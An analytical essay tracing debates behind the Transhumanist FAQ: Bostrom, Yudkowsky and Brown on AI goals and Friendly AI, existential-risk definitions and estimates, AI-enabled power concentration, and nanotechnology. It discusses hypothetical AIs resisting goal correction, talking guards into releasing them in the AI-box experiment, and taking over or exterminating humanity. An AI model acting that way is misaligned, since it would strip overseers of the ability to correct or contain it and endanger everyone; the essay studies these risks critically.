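Yudkowsky objected that people switch fundamental values all the time, for example when they change religion. His own had gone from eating, sleeping and surviving to serving humanity, then to bringing about a singularity, and finally to doing what is right. He also recalled two times when his entire moral system collapsed and another replaced it in about five seconds.

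Bostrom answered that values can certainly change without anyone rationally choosing the change, as they may at puberty. He also thought that the values people profess are often more like official policies than real motives, since few people would suffer torment and death for them. If someone finds that two supposedly fundamental values conflict, he argued, their fundamental value was really a weighted combination of the two. He allowed that an agent might rationally change a fundamental value in one situation, which he called the mind-scan case. He presumably meant that others could inspect the agent's mind and would treat the agent better if they found different values.

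Yudkowsky asked whether fundamental values were then just the values that don't change. The question was fair, because Bostrom had said he was almost tempted to define them as preferences that their owner would not want to change. On that definition, Bostrom was right that no being would want to change its fundamental values, but he had not shown that any particular AI would have them. He accepted part of this on 3 March, when he wrote that a human-level AI might revise conflicting values unless its value structure was very clear and unambiguous. His argument therefore applies to a coherent agent with definite goals, which somebody would first have to build.

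### Whether it would do what its makers meant

Brown had proposed that the FAQ ask for an understanding of human morality and respect for it. Bostrom objected that "understanding is not enough; the will must also be there". He wanted respect for human rights to be one of the AI's fundamental values, as concern for their children's welfare is for most people. For lesser machines, such as household robots, he also wanted cruder safeguards that would make certain harmful sequences of actions impossible.

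Brown then asked how anybody could make sure that an AI kept to its moral directives, a problem that he thought people glossed over. He considered increasingly capable machines:

- A simple automaton follows orders blindly, so a rule such as stopping when its front bumper hits something will usually work.
- A robot that can take an order such as "go paint the fence" and work out the details needs definitions of "harm" and "human", which will be wrong in some unusual cases. Sometimes it will have no permissible action at all, for instance if it can save one person's life only by injuring another.
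- A human-level AI would generate its own goals and might extend the principles its makers gave it. It could reason from the wrongness of harming humans to the wrongness of harming any living thing, conclude that killing cows is murder, and blow up a McDonald's to prevent it.
- A much more intelligent AI that could modify itself would interpret human principles in ways nobody had imagined, and might redesign the mechanism it used to interpret them.

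Bostrom thought the problem became easier again with a superintelligence, because its makers could express its values in human language. They could avoid cases like the attack on McDonald's by giving it the desire to interpret all its values as they had intended. This was a good idea, because the machine's own intelligence would then make up for gaps in the instructions. However, this desire is itself a value, and the makers would have to install it correctly before it could protect them from their other mistakes. A superintelligence would certainly understand an instruction in English, but Bostrom had insisted the day before that understanding was not enough, and he did not explain how the instruction would become the machine's motive.

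An AI's makers may not know what they want, either. In the last days of the dispute, Bostrom admitted that it is hard for people to say exactly what they would want if they could have anything, and that mistakes are always possible.

Brown replied that he had been talking about machines of human or moderately superhuman intelligence. Even people who share a philosophy argue bitterly about what it requires, so a set of principles does not determine what an AI will decide. He expected the AIs' values to change gradually as they met new situations, but much faster than human values do, because posthuman AIs would live hundreds or thousands of times faster. This did not worry him much, because the AIs would arrive at views that humans might share given the same intelligence and experience, and he thought people had no right to expect more.

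Bostrom disagreed, because the change might come from competition. If selection favoured selfish AIs that were indifferent to human welfare, they might exterminate people and take their resources. A few days earlier, he had hoped that selection would favour nice robots, because customers would want to buy them and the factories that made them would multiply. Both effects are possible, but robots sell mainly by pleasing their buyers, and other people also need protection. Bostrom had made an exception for buyers who were malicious or did not care about the risk to others, and wanted to prohibit what they might build.

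Yudkowsky asked who would be dumb enough to create an AI that wanted to survive, reproduce and compete with its own children. Bostrom suspected that many people would. He wrote that such an AI could evolve even if nobody set out to create one, as long as AIs differed from one another and passed on their differences. Yudkowsky concluded that he would have to build his own AI first.

Bostrom was willing to rely on confinement and close supervision for roughly human-level AIs. Yudkowsky pointed out that the goals of these AIs would still have to last once the AIs became much more intelligent. He also doubted that people could follow what a largely self-designed AI was doing, and compared them to a blind man trying to understand a painting one pixel at a time.

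### "Do what is right"

Yudkowsky objected to giving an AI any particular goals. On 23 February, he argued that nobody knows whether morality is arbitrary, so an AI that reasons with probabilities should allow some chance that certain outcomes really are better than others. He thought this chance would be enough to give the AI goals.

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 99% chance that nothing matters and a 1% chance that something does. If nothing matters, all its options have zero value.

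Expected value of an option = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × its value if something matters

The first term is the same for every option, so only the second affects the choice, and the AI would rank its options exactly as if it were certain that something mattered. If it also thought that joy was more likely than pain to be good, it would try to produce joy. Yudkowsky believed that an AI would reach goals in this way whatever goals it started with. He later wrote that "do what is right" might last a considerable time as an AI's fundamental value, but that nothing more specific would.

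On 25 February, Yudkowsky went further. He said that he could write an AI with no initial goals, and that superintelligences would probably have no separate goal systems at all. He argued that choices depend on knowledge and so change as intelligence grows, which made a perfectly constant goal system "a chimera". Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, which by definition requires a purpose. He allowed that an AI might have no emotions, like a cold but shrewd military commander, but said the commander still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

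The arithmetic above is sound, but it matters only to an agent that already wants to do whatever is objectively best. A machine that wants only to win at chess could agree that joy is probably better than pain and still have no reason to produce joy. The argument also needs a reason to think that joy is more likely than pain to be good. If both were equally likely to be good, the possibilities would cancel out. Bostrom had made a related point when he asked Brown by what standard an AI would "improve" its goals.

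Bostrom also complained that "do what is right" sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do", which is vacuous. Yudkowsky answered that doing what is right mattered more to him than anything else he wanted, and that he would give up even the singularity if he came to think it was wrong. The phrase means something to a person who already has views about right and wrong, but it gives a programmer almost nothing to work with.

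This disagreement affected their views on human survival. Yudkowsky would not let selfish, badly programmed AIs of less than human intelligence wipe out humanity, because people might have intrinsic moral value. Bostrom asked whether that also applied to AIs more intelligent than humans, since he did not want to be wiped out by those either. Yudkowsky said it did not, and that he was content to let them judge for themselves. He would oppose any attempt to exterminate humanity, but thought that a being intelligent enough to do it with no chance of a horrible mistake could do it despite his opposition.

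Yudkowsky ended by predicting that any facts, goals or reasoning methods that programmers gave an AI would be wrong, and that the AI would eventually replace them. Bostrom called this an open question in his reply of 4 March. He thought that with enough care people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate them.

Bostrom argued more convincingly about whether an AI needs goals and would want to keep them, but Yudkowsky and Brown were more realistic about how likely programmers were to get those goals wrong.

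### Creating Friendly AI

By 2001, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about building benevolent goals into AI. *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work he wrote for the Singularity Institute, explained how to do it. "Friendly" was his term for an AI whose goals are benevolent towards humans. The work became the only reference for the FAQ's answer about machines and unaugmented humans.

In the simplest form of his design, the AI's only ultimate goal is friendliness, and it wants other things only because it predicts they will help it be friendly. For example, it would try to become more intelligent because it could then help people more. If it came to expect that an improvement would make it harm people, it would no longer have a reason to want it. It would also value its own survival only as a means to friendliness. RatioBotII's subgoals depend on its list in the same way.

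Yudkowsky criticised what he called the adversarial attitude, in which designers imagine that an AI will naturally have selfish desires and then try to restrain it with rules. He wanted them to build an AI that had no such desires and wished to be friendly. Bostrom had told Brown much the same thing in 1999, when he denied that he was proposing coercion.

Yudkowsky still believed that programmers would make mistakes, so he wanted the AI to treat its current description of friendliness as an approximation that might be wrong, and their statements as evidence about what friendliness really was. If they corrected the description, the AI would learn more about its goal. An AI that took the description itself as its goal would have a reason to resist correction, because afterward it would pursue something else. Yudkowsky also proposed injunctions, which would forbid certain actions even when the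 AI's reasoning appeared to justify them. They resemble the crude safeguards that Bostrom wanted for household robots.

This was a better answer to Brown's worry about faulty definitions than telling the AI to interpret its values as intended, because it gave the AI a reason to welcome correction. But the programmers would still have to make the AI treat their statements as evidence about friendliness, and if they got that wrong, the AI might not accept their corrections.

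### The 2003 answer

In the 2003 version, Bostrom left out pets and livestock and began with human society, which he said is always at risk from one group deciding to enslave or slaughter another. Modern societies have laws and institutions to prevent this, which do not depend on everyone having equal abilities. They already protect people with diminished physical or mental capacities who live alongside the exceptionally strong and talented. Adding some people with enhanced abilities would not necessarily lead to genocide or enslavement. He expected people to enhance themselves in many ways and to different degrees, without splitting into two hostile species.

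Bostrom illustrated this with height. The tallest 90% of the population could get together and kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. A well-organised society can evidently hold together even though it contains many possible coalitions strong enough to exterminate everyone else. He still thought discrimination and inequality could become serious problems, and recommended tolerance, stable democratic traditions and an international rule of law.

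He then considered the exceptional case in which one being, or a small group, had abilities so enhanced that it could take over the planet. He wrote that this was not imminent, but that superintelligent machines might raise the concern in a few decades. Their creators would have to make sure that the machines had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. He thought a superintelligence should have "a clear goal structure that has friendliness to humans as its top goal", and that its builders should have to argue, before running it, that doing so was safer than the alternatives.

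This goes further than the moral code of 1999, in which Bostrom wanted a superintelligence to respect human rights while it pursued its own goals. Such a machine may have a reason to exploit any gap in its rules against harming people. A machine whose main purpose is to benefit people has no such reason, though it could do terrible damage if it were wrong about what benefits them.

In the answer about extinction, Bostrom wrote that the AI systems of 2003 and their near-term successors did not threaten human existence, but that a superintelligence could if careless or malicious designers gave it goals that amounted to indifference or hostility to human welfare. He had also contrasted friendly values with indifference and hostility in his 1999 reply to Brown. In 2003, he added that the first superintelligence might serve only a few people, such as its programmers or the corporation that commissioned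 it. Most of humanity would then permanently lose the chance to share in the benefits, even if nobody was killed.

### Where the comparison with institutions stops working

Tall people have many reasons not to attack short people. Some of their children, friends and customers are short. Those only slightly above the dividing line might worry about being attacked next. A tall person who attacked alone would soon face the police, who together are much stronger than any individual. People with moderate enhancements would be in much the same position, so the comparison works fairly well for them.

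By definition, the police and the army could not stop a superintelligence that can take over the planet. Such a machine would not need to persuade allies to join it, either. Bostrom noted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that once the first AI exists, further copies cost almost nothing apart from the hardware. One machine could therefore become a large group whose members all had the same goals.

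Bostrom's continuum of enhanced people also depends on gradual change. If AI went from human-level to superintelligent in only days, as he thought possible, institutions would have little time to adapt, and there would be few beings of intermediate ability to balance the strongest.

Many people obey the law because they fear punishment or need the goodwill of others. A superintelligence might have neither reason. The comparison with livestock, which Bostrom dropped after 1998, fits this situation better than the comparison with tall people. Farm animals live in well-organised societies with courts and police, but these institutions protect them only as far as humans want.

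Even among humans, height is a favourable example, because it has rarely divided people into political groups as race and caste have. Institutions that were supposed to protect people have often helped to oppress them, and slavery was legal in many countries for centuries. An enhanced elite that controlled the legislature might be able to harm everyone else legally.

Bostrom asked for friendly goals because he saw that institutions might not restrain a superintelligence. But three of the answer's four paragraphs are about human societies and only one is about a being that could take over the planet, so readers get little idea of how much more serious the second problem is.

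### Bostrom's reasons for making friendliness the top goal

The ethics paper contains much of the reasoning that Bostrom left out of the FAQ's final paragraph. He warned against imagining a superintelligence as a tool or as a very clever human. It could make its own plans, and it could have almost any motive, an idea he later called the orthogonality thesis. Its only goal might be to serve humanity, with no wish to free itself, or to make as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. If a well-meaning team made a serious mistake in designing its goals, a superintelligence could, without hating anyone, turn the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

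The first superintelligence might also have no rivals. Bostrom thought it could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their interference. Keeping it on an isolated computer with only a text connection might not help, because it could persuade its handlers to let it out. He cited Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded his guards by text to release him. Bostrom called these results only preliminary, and a few role-playing games between volunteers are weak evidence about a superintelligence. In 1999, he had recommended confinement for AIs of about human level.

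Bostrom concluded that the best protection was to give the machine philanthropic values, with friendliness as its top goal. He wanted these values to cover more than humans, since he thought many other sentient creatures should probably also receive a significant share of the benefits. If the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and good life, so it was more important to make sure everyone received something than to argue about the exact distribution.

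The paper also contains a clearer version of Bostrom's 1999 argument about stable goals. He argued that someone who cares about you also wants to go on caring, so a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you was never really your friend. Bostrom now said explicitly that this need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may not have a top goal at all, which answers Yudkowsky's example of people who change religion. The argument does apply to a superintelligence with a definite top goal, and Bostrom considered this a good reason to build one that way. He had asked for a "clear goal structure" in the FAQ without giving this reason.

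A machine would preserve a bad goal for the same reason, as in the paperclip example. The designers might therefore have only one chance to choose its goal correctly. Bostrom still thought they could ask the superintelligence for help. It could work out what they really meant by a request, or estimate how they would judge an outcome if they were more intelligent and had thought about it for a very long time. But he now warned that this help did not justify complacency about the machine's initial goals, and he left open how to define friendliness and put it into practice.

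He also described a failure that his 1999 proposal could not prevent. A superintelligence might create a world that people today would consider desirable but that had irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. This could happen even if it interpreted its instructions exactly as its makers intended, because they might have asked for the wrong thing.

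## How the FAQ defined existential risk and estimated it

In July 1998, Bostrom asked whether the use of new technologies in war might cause human extinction. Aegis wrote a reassuring draft reply that relied on the historical trend towards cooperation. She also expected new technologies to help people break away from oppressive governments. She may have been right about the trend, but it is a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because one exception would be enough to cause it.

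The corresponding answer in the 2003 version begins with "Yes". Bostrom wrote that people urgently needed to analyse the risks before they materialised, and he named biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI as especially dangerous. He condensed most of his reasoning from his longer paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which introduced the concept the answer depends on.

### The definition

The FAQ defined an existential risk as an event that would wipe out intelligent life or "permanently and drastically cripple its potential". Bostrom contrasted existential risks with endurable ones, such as car crashes, floods and nuclear meltdowns. These may kill the people exposed to them, but humanity recovers.

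The paper has a fuller scheme, which sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover.

| Who is at risk | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| A country or people | Recession | Genocide |
| Everyone | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom classed disasters as "endurable" only because humanity could eventually recover from them. His examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, both of which he called extremely horrible. He wrote that even the worst disasters of the past, including the world wars and the Black Death, had not determined the long-term fate of the species and were "mere ripples" from that perspective, though he also called them tragic for the people affected.

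The definition refers to intelligent life rather than to humans, so if people gradually became posthuman until no ordinary humans remained, that would not in itself be an existential disaster. The wording fits hostile AI less well, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would itself be intelligent, and someone could argue that intelligent life had survived. Bostrom plainly meant to include this case, since he listed it in the paper among the causes of extinction. He could say that a universe of paperclip factories would realise almost none of intelligent life's potential, but then the definition depends on a value judgement even for a disaster that almost everyone would recognise.

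### Why people prepare badly for such risks

People have long experience of accidents, wars and floods, and have built institutions to deal with them, but existential risks are newer. In the paper, Bostrom said the first man-made one came with the first atomic bomb test, when some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted it as a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time.

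The Transhumanist FAQ also states that, by definition, no existential disaster has yet happened. This is true of extinction, but it is less certain that no past disaster has crippled humanity's potential, because people might be living with the results without knowing it.

Societies usually learn about safety from their mistakes, which is impossible after extinction. In the journal version of the paper, Bostrom argued that people would therefore have to anticipate new threats and bear the costs of prevention before a disaster showed it was necessary. Smaller events can sometimes help, as when impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate how often large ones will hit the Earth, but he thought that most of the serious risks had no such precedent.

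The FAQ also gives an economic reason why existential risk is neglected. Reducing it is a global public good, so everyone benefits, including people who contribute nothing. Suppose a defence costs $100 billion and is worth $10 billion to each of fifty countries. It would be worth $500 billion to them in total, but no country would gain by paying for it alone, and each would do best if the others paid. Future generations have even more at stake and cannot pay. Bostrom concluded that transhumanists had a moral duty to support work on reducing existential risk, because self-interest would not produce enough of it.

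Bostrom complained in the paper that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. Free-riding only partly explains this neglect, since research was cheap enough that he thought a million dollars would vastly increase the amount of it. His other suggestions probably explain more. The gravest risks came from technologies that people had only recently begun to understand, the subject was speculative and crossed many disciplines, and it was depressing to think about.

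### The list and its order

The FAQ lists five dangers without indicating that their order matters. The paper ranks eleven possible causes of extinction, roughly from most to least probable, though Bostrom offered the ranking mainly as a starting point for discussion.

| Danger | Rank in the 2002 paper | Place in the 2003 FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | 1 | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 2 | 4 |
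| Shutdown of a simulation in which people live | 3 | Left out |
| Badly programmed superintelligence | 4 | 3 |
| Engineered pathogen | 5 | 2 |
| Accidental gray goo | 6 | 1, with other nanotechnology |
| Something unforeseen | 7 | 5 |
| Physics experiment that goes wrong | 8 | Only in the answer about bans |
| Natural disease | 9 | Left out |
| Asteroid or comet | 10 | Only in the answer about bans |
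| Runaway global warming | 11 | Left out |

Bostrom expected the gravest risks of the coming decades to be human-made. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be surprising if one wiped them out in the next century or two. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of causing extinction each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion. Humans have no comparable record of surviving new technologies. Bostrom added that people can only look back on a history their ancestors survived, and he did not think anyone yet knew how much this weakened the argument.

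Nuclear war fell from second place to fourth on the list. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that existing arsenals were probably too small to kill everyone, though future arms races could enlarge them. Nuclear war might also destroy civilisation, and the survivors might fail to rebuild it. "Existential Risks" suggests they could fail because earlier generations have already used up much of the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to extract, though surviving technical knowledge would help. On this account, nuclear war is on the list largely because it could permanently cripple humanity's potential.

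In the paper's example of a badly programmed superintelligence, its makers mistakenly give it a subgoal as its ultimate goal. When someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the questioner in the process. Bostrom thought a conventional war between people and robots of roughly human ability, a common scenario in the mass media, was extremely unlikely to exterminate humanity.

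If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, people today might be living in one, and somebody could switch it off. Bostrom had argued in the paper that it would be intellectually dishonest to leave out this risk. He left it out of the FAQ anyway, perhaps because it would have been hard to explain briefly to sceptical outsiders.

The FAQ's ordering of the risks has dated. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten for AI, the highest of any risk, and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. He gave no separate figure for nanotechnology. The FAQ's entry for unknown dangers has held up better. Bostrom observed that all the other risks on the list were unknown a century earlier, and that people had clearly understood several of them only in the previous two decades, so it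 was reasonable to expect more such discoveries.

### Disasters that leave people alive

The paper divides existential disasters into four kinds, named partly after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, perhaps because a world government prevents it. In a shriek, posthumans arise but realise only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. A whimper is the gradual loss of what people value after a posthuman civilisation has begun.

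The FAQ uses one such hypothetical case, a superintelligence that serves a single person or a small group. The machine does exactly what its owner wants, and nobody can stop it because it plans better than any rival and quickly develops new technologies. The owner keeps the benefits, while everyone else lives an ordinary human life and dies at the usual age. Intelligent life survives, but almost everyone loses the chance of a posthuman future. Whether this is an existential disaster depends on how long it lasts. If the owner's heirs relented after a century and shared everything, humanity would recover, and the disaster would have been endurable.

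In the paper, Bostrom wrote that a regime like this could count as a shriek, "depending on" the values of the machine's owners or designers. The FAQ omits that condition and calls the scenario an existential risk. The paper's version is more accurate, because a generous owner could tell the machine to share its benefits with everybody, though people would still have lost their say in the future. The FAQ does not discuss whether that loss alone would be drastic enough to qualify as an existential risk.

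It also does not explain why such a regime would be permanent, when every past dictatorship has either ended or remained vulnerable. Rose Hadshar gave some reasons in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 guide for people choosing careers. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. An AI government could keep applying a dictator's values after the dictator died. And if one regime ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could defeat it.

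Hadshar described several ways to reach that point. A head of state might have military AIs loyal to him rather than to the law, or a company might build secret loyalties into systems that governments later adopted. The owners of the best AI might also become rich enough to bypass governments, or use their systems to mislead people about what was happening. Large projects have always needed many willing people, as the Manhattan Project did with its 130,000 workers at its peak. AI workers could remove that restraint even if no single machine was overwhelmingly superior, whereas Bostrom's scenario depended on the power of the first superintelligence.

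*Extreme power concentration*, a piece on the forum LessWrong, also makes a similar point about soldiers who can refuse orders and officials who can delay them. It assumes that people have more or less solved the problem of making AI obey its operators, and admits that this is "a tall ask". The FAQ's scenario needs the same assumption, because a machine with badly chosen goals would not serve its owner. Progress in controlling AI could therefore make this danger worse.

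*A Framework for Understanding the Convergence* (2026) describes a possible "neo-feudal equilibrium" in which a tiny class of infrastructure owners holds power. Its argument combines the economic effects of AI with twenty years of democratic decline. The FAQ raised the basic concern more than two decades earlier, but it said almost nothing about how the economy or existing governments would affect the outcome. The problem was still neglected in 2025, when 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration.

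Hadshar considered whether such a future might be acceptable. AI could make everyone rich, and rulers who were completely secure would have less reason to torture or censor people. She did not find this especially convincing, because secure rulers might also be cruel or make their own moral errors permanent. Under the FAQ's definition, rulers who permanently barred people from posthumanity would cause an existential disaster even if those people lived comfortably.

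Bostrom objected to only some forms of central control. In an appendix to the paper, he described AIs and uploads that copy themselves quickly and compete for resources. Those that spent some of their resources on "hobbies", his term for unproductive activities that people value, might lose out to those that spent everything on competition. This could end in a whimper. Preventing it might require a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the top, such as a democratic world government. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) acknowledged that if a singleton adopted policies that stopped growth, it would have no competitors to force it to change. When individual countries have adopted such policies, others have continued to develop and eventually forced them to change.

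### The 20% estimate

Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that it would be "unduly optimistic" to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 20%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers disasters from any cause, including AI, that happen before people have the chance to become posthuman. He gave no date for that. A constant risk of one in a thousand each year would add up to 20% in about 223 years, so even someone who thought the world was fairly safe could accept the figure if posthumanity was far enough away.

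It is also unclear whether the 20% includes the case of the selfish owner, because that depends on who counts as "we". The owner gets the opportunity to become posthuman, but nearly everyone else does not.

The FAQ gives no calculation to support the number. It mentions direct and indirect methods of estimating the risk but applies neither, and it states that every estimate includes a large subjective factor. In the paper, Bostrom explained that the direct method is to give each disaster a probability, add the probabilities and subtract the total from one. This works only if each probability is the chance that the disaster happens first and determines the outcome. Otherwise the method counts some futures twice. For example, five independent risks of 10% each leave a 59% chance of avoiding all of them, but subtraction gives 50%.

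Five independent risks of about 4.4% each would produce a total of 20%, so the claim is not extravagant. But Bostrom did not assign probabilities to the individual disasters in either text, so readers cannot check how he reached the total.

The indirect methods use general facts about the world. One method infers from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that visibly colonises space must be extremely improbable. If humanity has not yet passed that step, its prospects are poor. Bostrom thought the step could well lie in the distant past, perhaps at the origin of life, so the argument provided little information about the future. Finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps were easy.

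Bostrom also discussed the Doomsday argument, which assumes that people should think of themselves as random members of the set of everyone who will ever live. A person alive today would be unusually early if trillions of people were still to come, so the argument raises the probability that there will be far fewer. Bostrom thought the reasoning might be sound in theory but that some of its conditions did not hold in reality. His own simulation argument reduced the number of plausible good futures, but he again gave no figure.

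After reviewing all this, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and called this his subjective opinion. The FAQ gives 20% without explaining the difference. He may have wanted a more moderate figure in a document that spoke for a whole movement. In 2009, he described the 25% as applying to "this century", a time limit that the paper had not stated and that makes the claim considerably stronger.

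Two books in the FAQ's references gave their own estimates. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of not surviving the next five centuries, partly because of the Doomsday argument. That is about 7% a century if the risk is constant. The astronomer Martin Rees thought present civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century, though it might recover from a collapse. Bostrom warned in 2009 that publication bias might explain such alarming figures, since people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

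Surveys reduce this bias but do not remove it. At a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%. A 2022 forecasting tournament compared experts on particular risks with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who considered only disasters caused by AI.

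| Estimate by | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Humanity fails to survive | Five centuries | 30% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | Not stated | At least 25% |
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation fails to survive | Twenty-first century | At least 50% |
| Bostrom in the FAQ, 2003 | Existential disaster | Before the opportunity to become posthuman | At least 20% |
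| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | By 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | One century | About 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% (median) |
| Risk experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment by AI | Varied with the wording | 5–10% (medians) |

Experts on catastrophic risk have therefore often given figures near Bostrom's, while skilled general forecasters have given much lower ones. But the forecasters had a poor record on AI. They gave it only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The rows also describe different events, so someone could consistently give a low estimate for extinction and a higher one for existential disaster as the FAQ defines it.

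Bostrom wrote in the paper that existential risk would deserve very serious attention even if its probability were about 1% rather than 20%, because so much was at stake.

### Whether the definition assumes transhumanism

Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to identify as a transhumanist, has become a persistent critic of the concept of existential risk. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) examined difficulties in Bostrom's wording. In a later interview with R. U. Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres said that existential risk originally meant "anything that might prevent us from creating a posthuman civilization".

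This is not quite what Bostrom wrote, because his definition does not mention posthumans, and shrieks and whimpers happen after some form of posthumanity has arisen. But Torres is right about the connection. A crunch is by definition a failure to reach posthumanity, and the paper cites the 1999 version of the FAQ to explain that term. The 2003 version describes the harm to the selfish owner's victims as the loss of "the benefits of posthumanity".

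The paper's most debatable example is technological arrest, in which people never become posthuman because the technical difficulties are too great. Nobody dies or loses any freedom, yet Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster. As he noted, this meant that humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, objected that under this definition, a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress is a catastrophe. They thought many people would find it strange to equate such a world with extinction in a nuclear war. They also doubted that transhumanists could speak for humanity. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

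Cremer and Kemp also worried that efforts to prevent existential disasters could do harm. Bostrom had written in the paper that respect for national sovereignty was no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. He thought that in an extreme case, a coalition might have to use force against a country that insisted on developing assemblers without adequate regulation. The FAQ does not include this argument. A government that also regarded technological stagnation as an existential disaster could try to apply the same reasoning to countries that only obstructed progress, although Bostrom did not propose this.

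One possible reply is that two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad, as murder and theft are both crimes. This defends the definition, but it defends the FAQ's rule of thumb of minimising existential risk less well, because the rule gives no more weight to avoiding extinction than to avoiding permanent stagnation.

Another reply is that potential consists of options, so a society that chose to live simply but remained free to change its mind would not have lost anything permanently. This answers the objection in the case where a world government forbids progress, because the ban takes the choice away from everyone, including people who would never have used it. It does not answer the objection in the case of technological arrest, where there was never a real option to lose.

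Bostrom later revised the definition to refer to the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". This leaves room for disagreement about what is desirable, but Cremer and Kemp pointed out that his revised list of existential disasters still includes the failure to reach technological maturity. None of the questions in Bostrom's *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013) mentions transhumanism or posthumans, so by then he was presenting the subject separately from the movement, even if the ideas were not entirely separate.

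Cremer and Kemp proposed studying extinction and global catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. This would allow people with very different values to work together on pandemics or hostile AI. However, permanent rule by one person might involve neither extinction nor mass death, so researchers would need some values, though not transhumanist ones, to explain why it belonged on their list of risks. Hadshar objects to concentrated power on the grounds of tyranny, injustice and the loss of different ways of life, and these objections apply equally to people who want to stay human.

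Torres has since widened the attack, coining with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs that begins with transhumanism and extropianism and ends with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents these beliefs as a motive for trying to build artificial general intelligence. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label explains anything. An idea's origins don't determine whether it is sound, and someone who rejects every belief on the list can still agree that it would be terrible if an AI killed everyone.

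The sociologist Steve Fuller made the opposite complaint in a 2015 essay for the IEET, a think tank that Bostrom co-founded. He found the idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", because Bostrom treated risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. He preferred the example of Herman Kahn, an American strategist who planned for life after nuclear war. Fuller argued that preparing for disaster had encouraged useful inventions, including the internet, and that a severe disruption could help people pursue ideals that ordinary politics would block.

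Fuller wrote in his opening paragraph, which the Lifeboat Foundation also posted, that the probability of these disasters might be relatively small, whereas Bostrom had put it at no less than 20% or 25%. Fuller also wrote that Bostrom refused to consider whether a human mind might exist outside a human body, although the FAQ devotes an answer to uploading.

Fuller thought a disaster was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. He may be right, but the FAQ would normally class such a disaster as endurable, and an argument about how survivors might benefit doesn't apply to extinction. He also took comfort that the Cold War never reached its worst case. According to a report that Bostrom cited in the paper, President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

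## Nanotechnology as a weapon

Destructive nanotechnology came first on both of Bostrom's lists of dangers. The machines he feared still do not exist, but most of his argument would apply to any weapon that is cheap, easy to hide and hard to defend against. People now make a very similar case about biology and AI.

### The assembler

Bostrom used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular manufacturing, in which machines would control exactly where each chemical reaction happened. The idea came from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). The 1998 drafts contain little about it. William John's July compilation has only a few sentences, which mention self-copying robots that might one day make houses and spaceships. On 4 August Bostrom posted the question "What is nanotechnology?" without an answer.

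In the 2003 version, Bostrom described the assembler as a molecular construction device with one or more tiny robotic arms under computer control. An arm would pick up a reactive molecule, hold it against the right spot on the workpiece until it bonded, then fetch the next one. An advanced assembler could make almost any chemically stable structure, including another assembler. Ribosomes in cells already do something similar when they follow genetic instructions to join amino acids one by one into proteins. The assembler would extend this ability from proteins to materials such as diamond.

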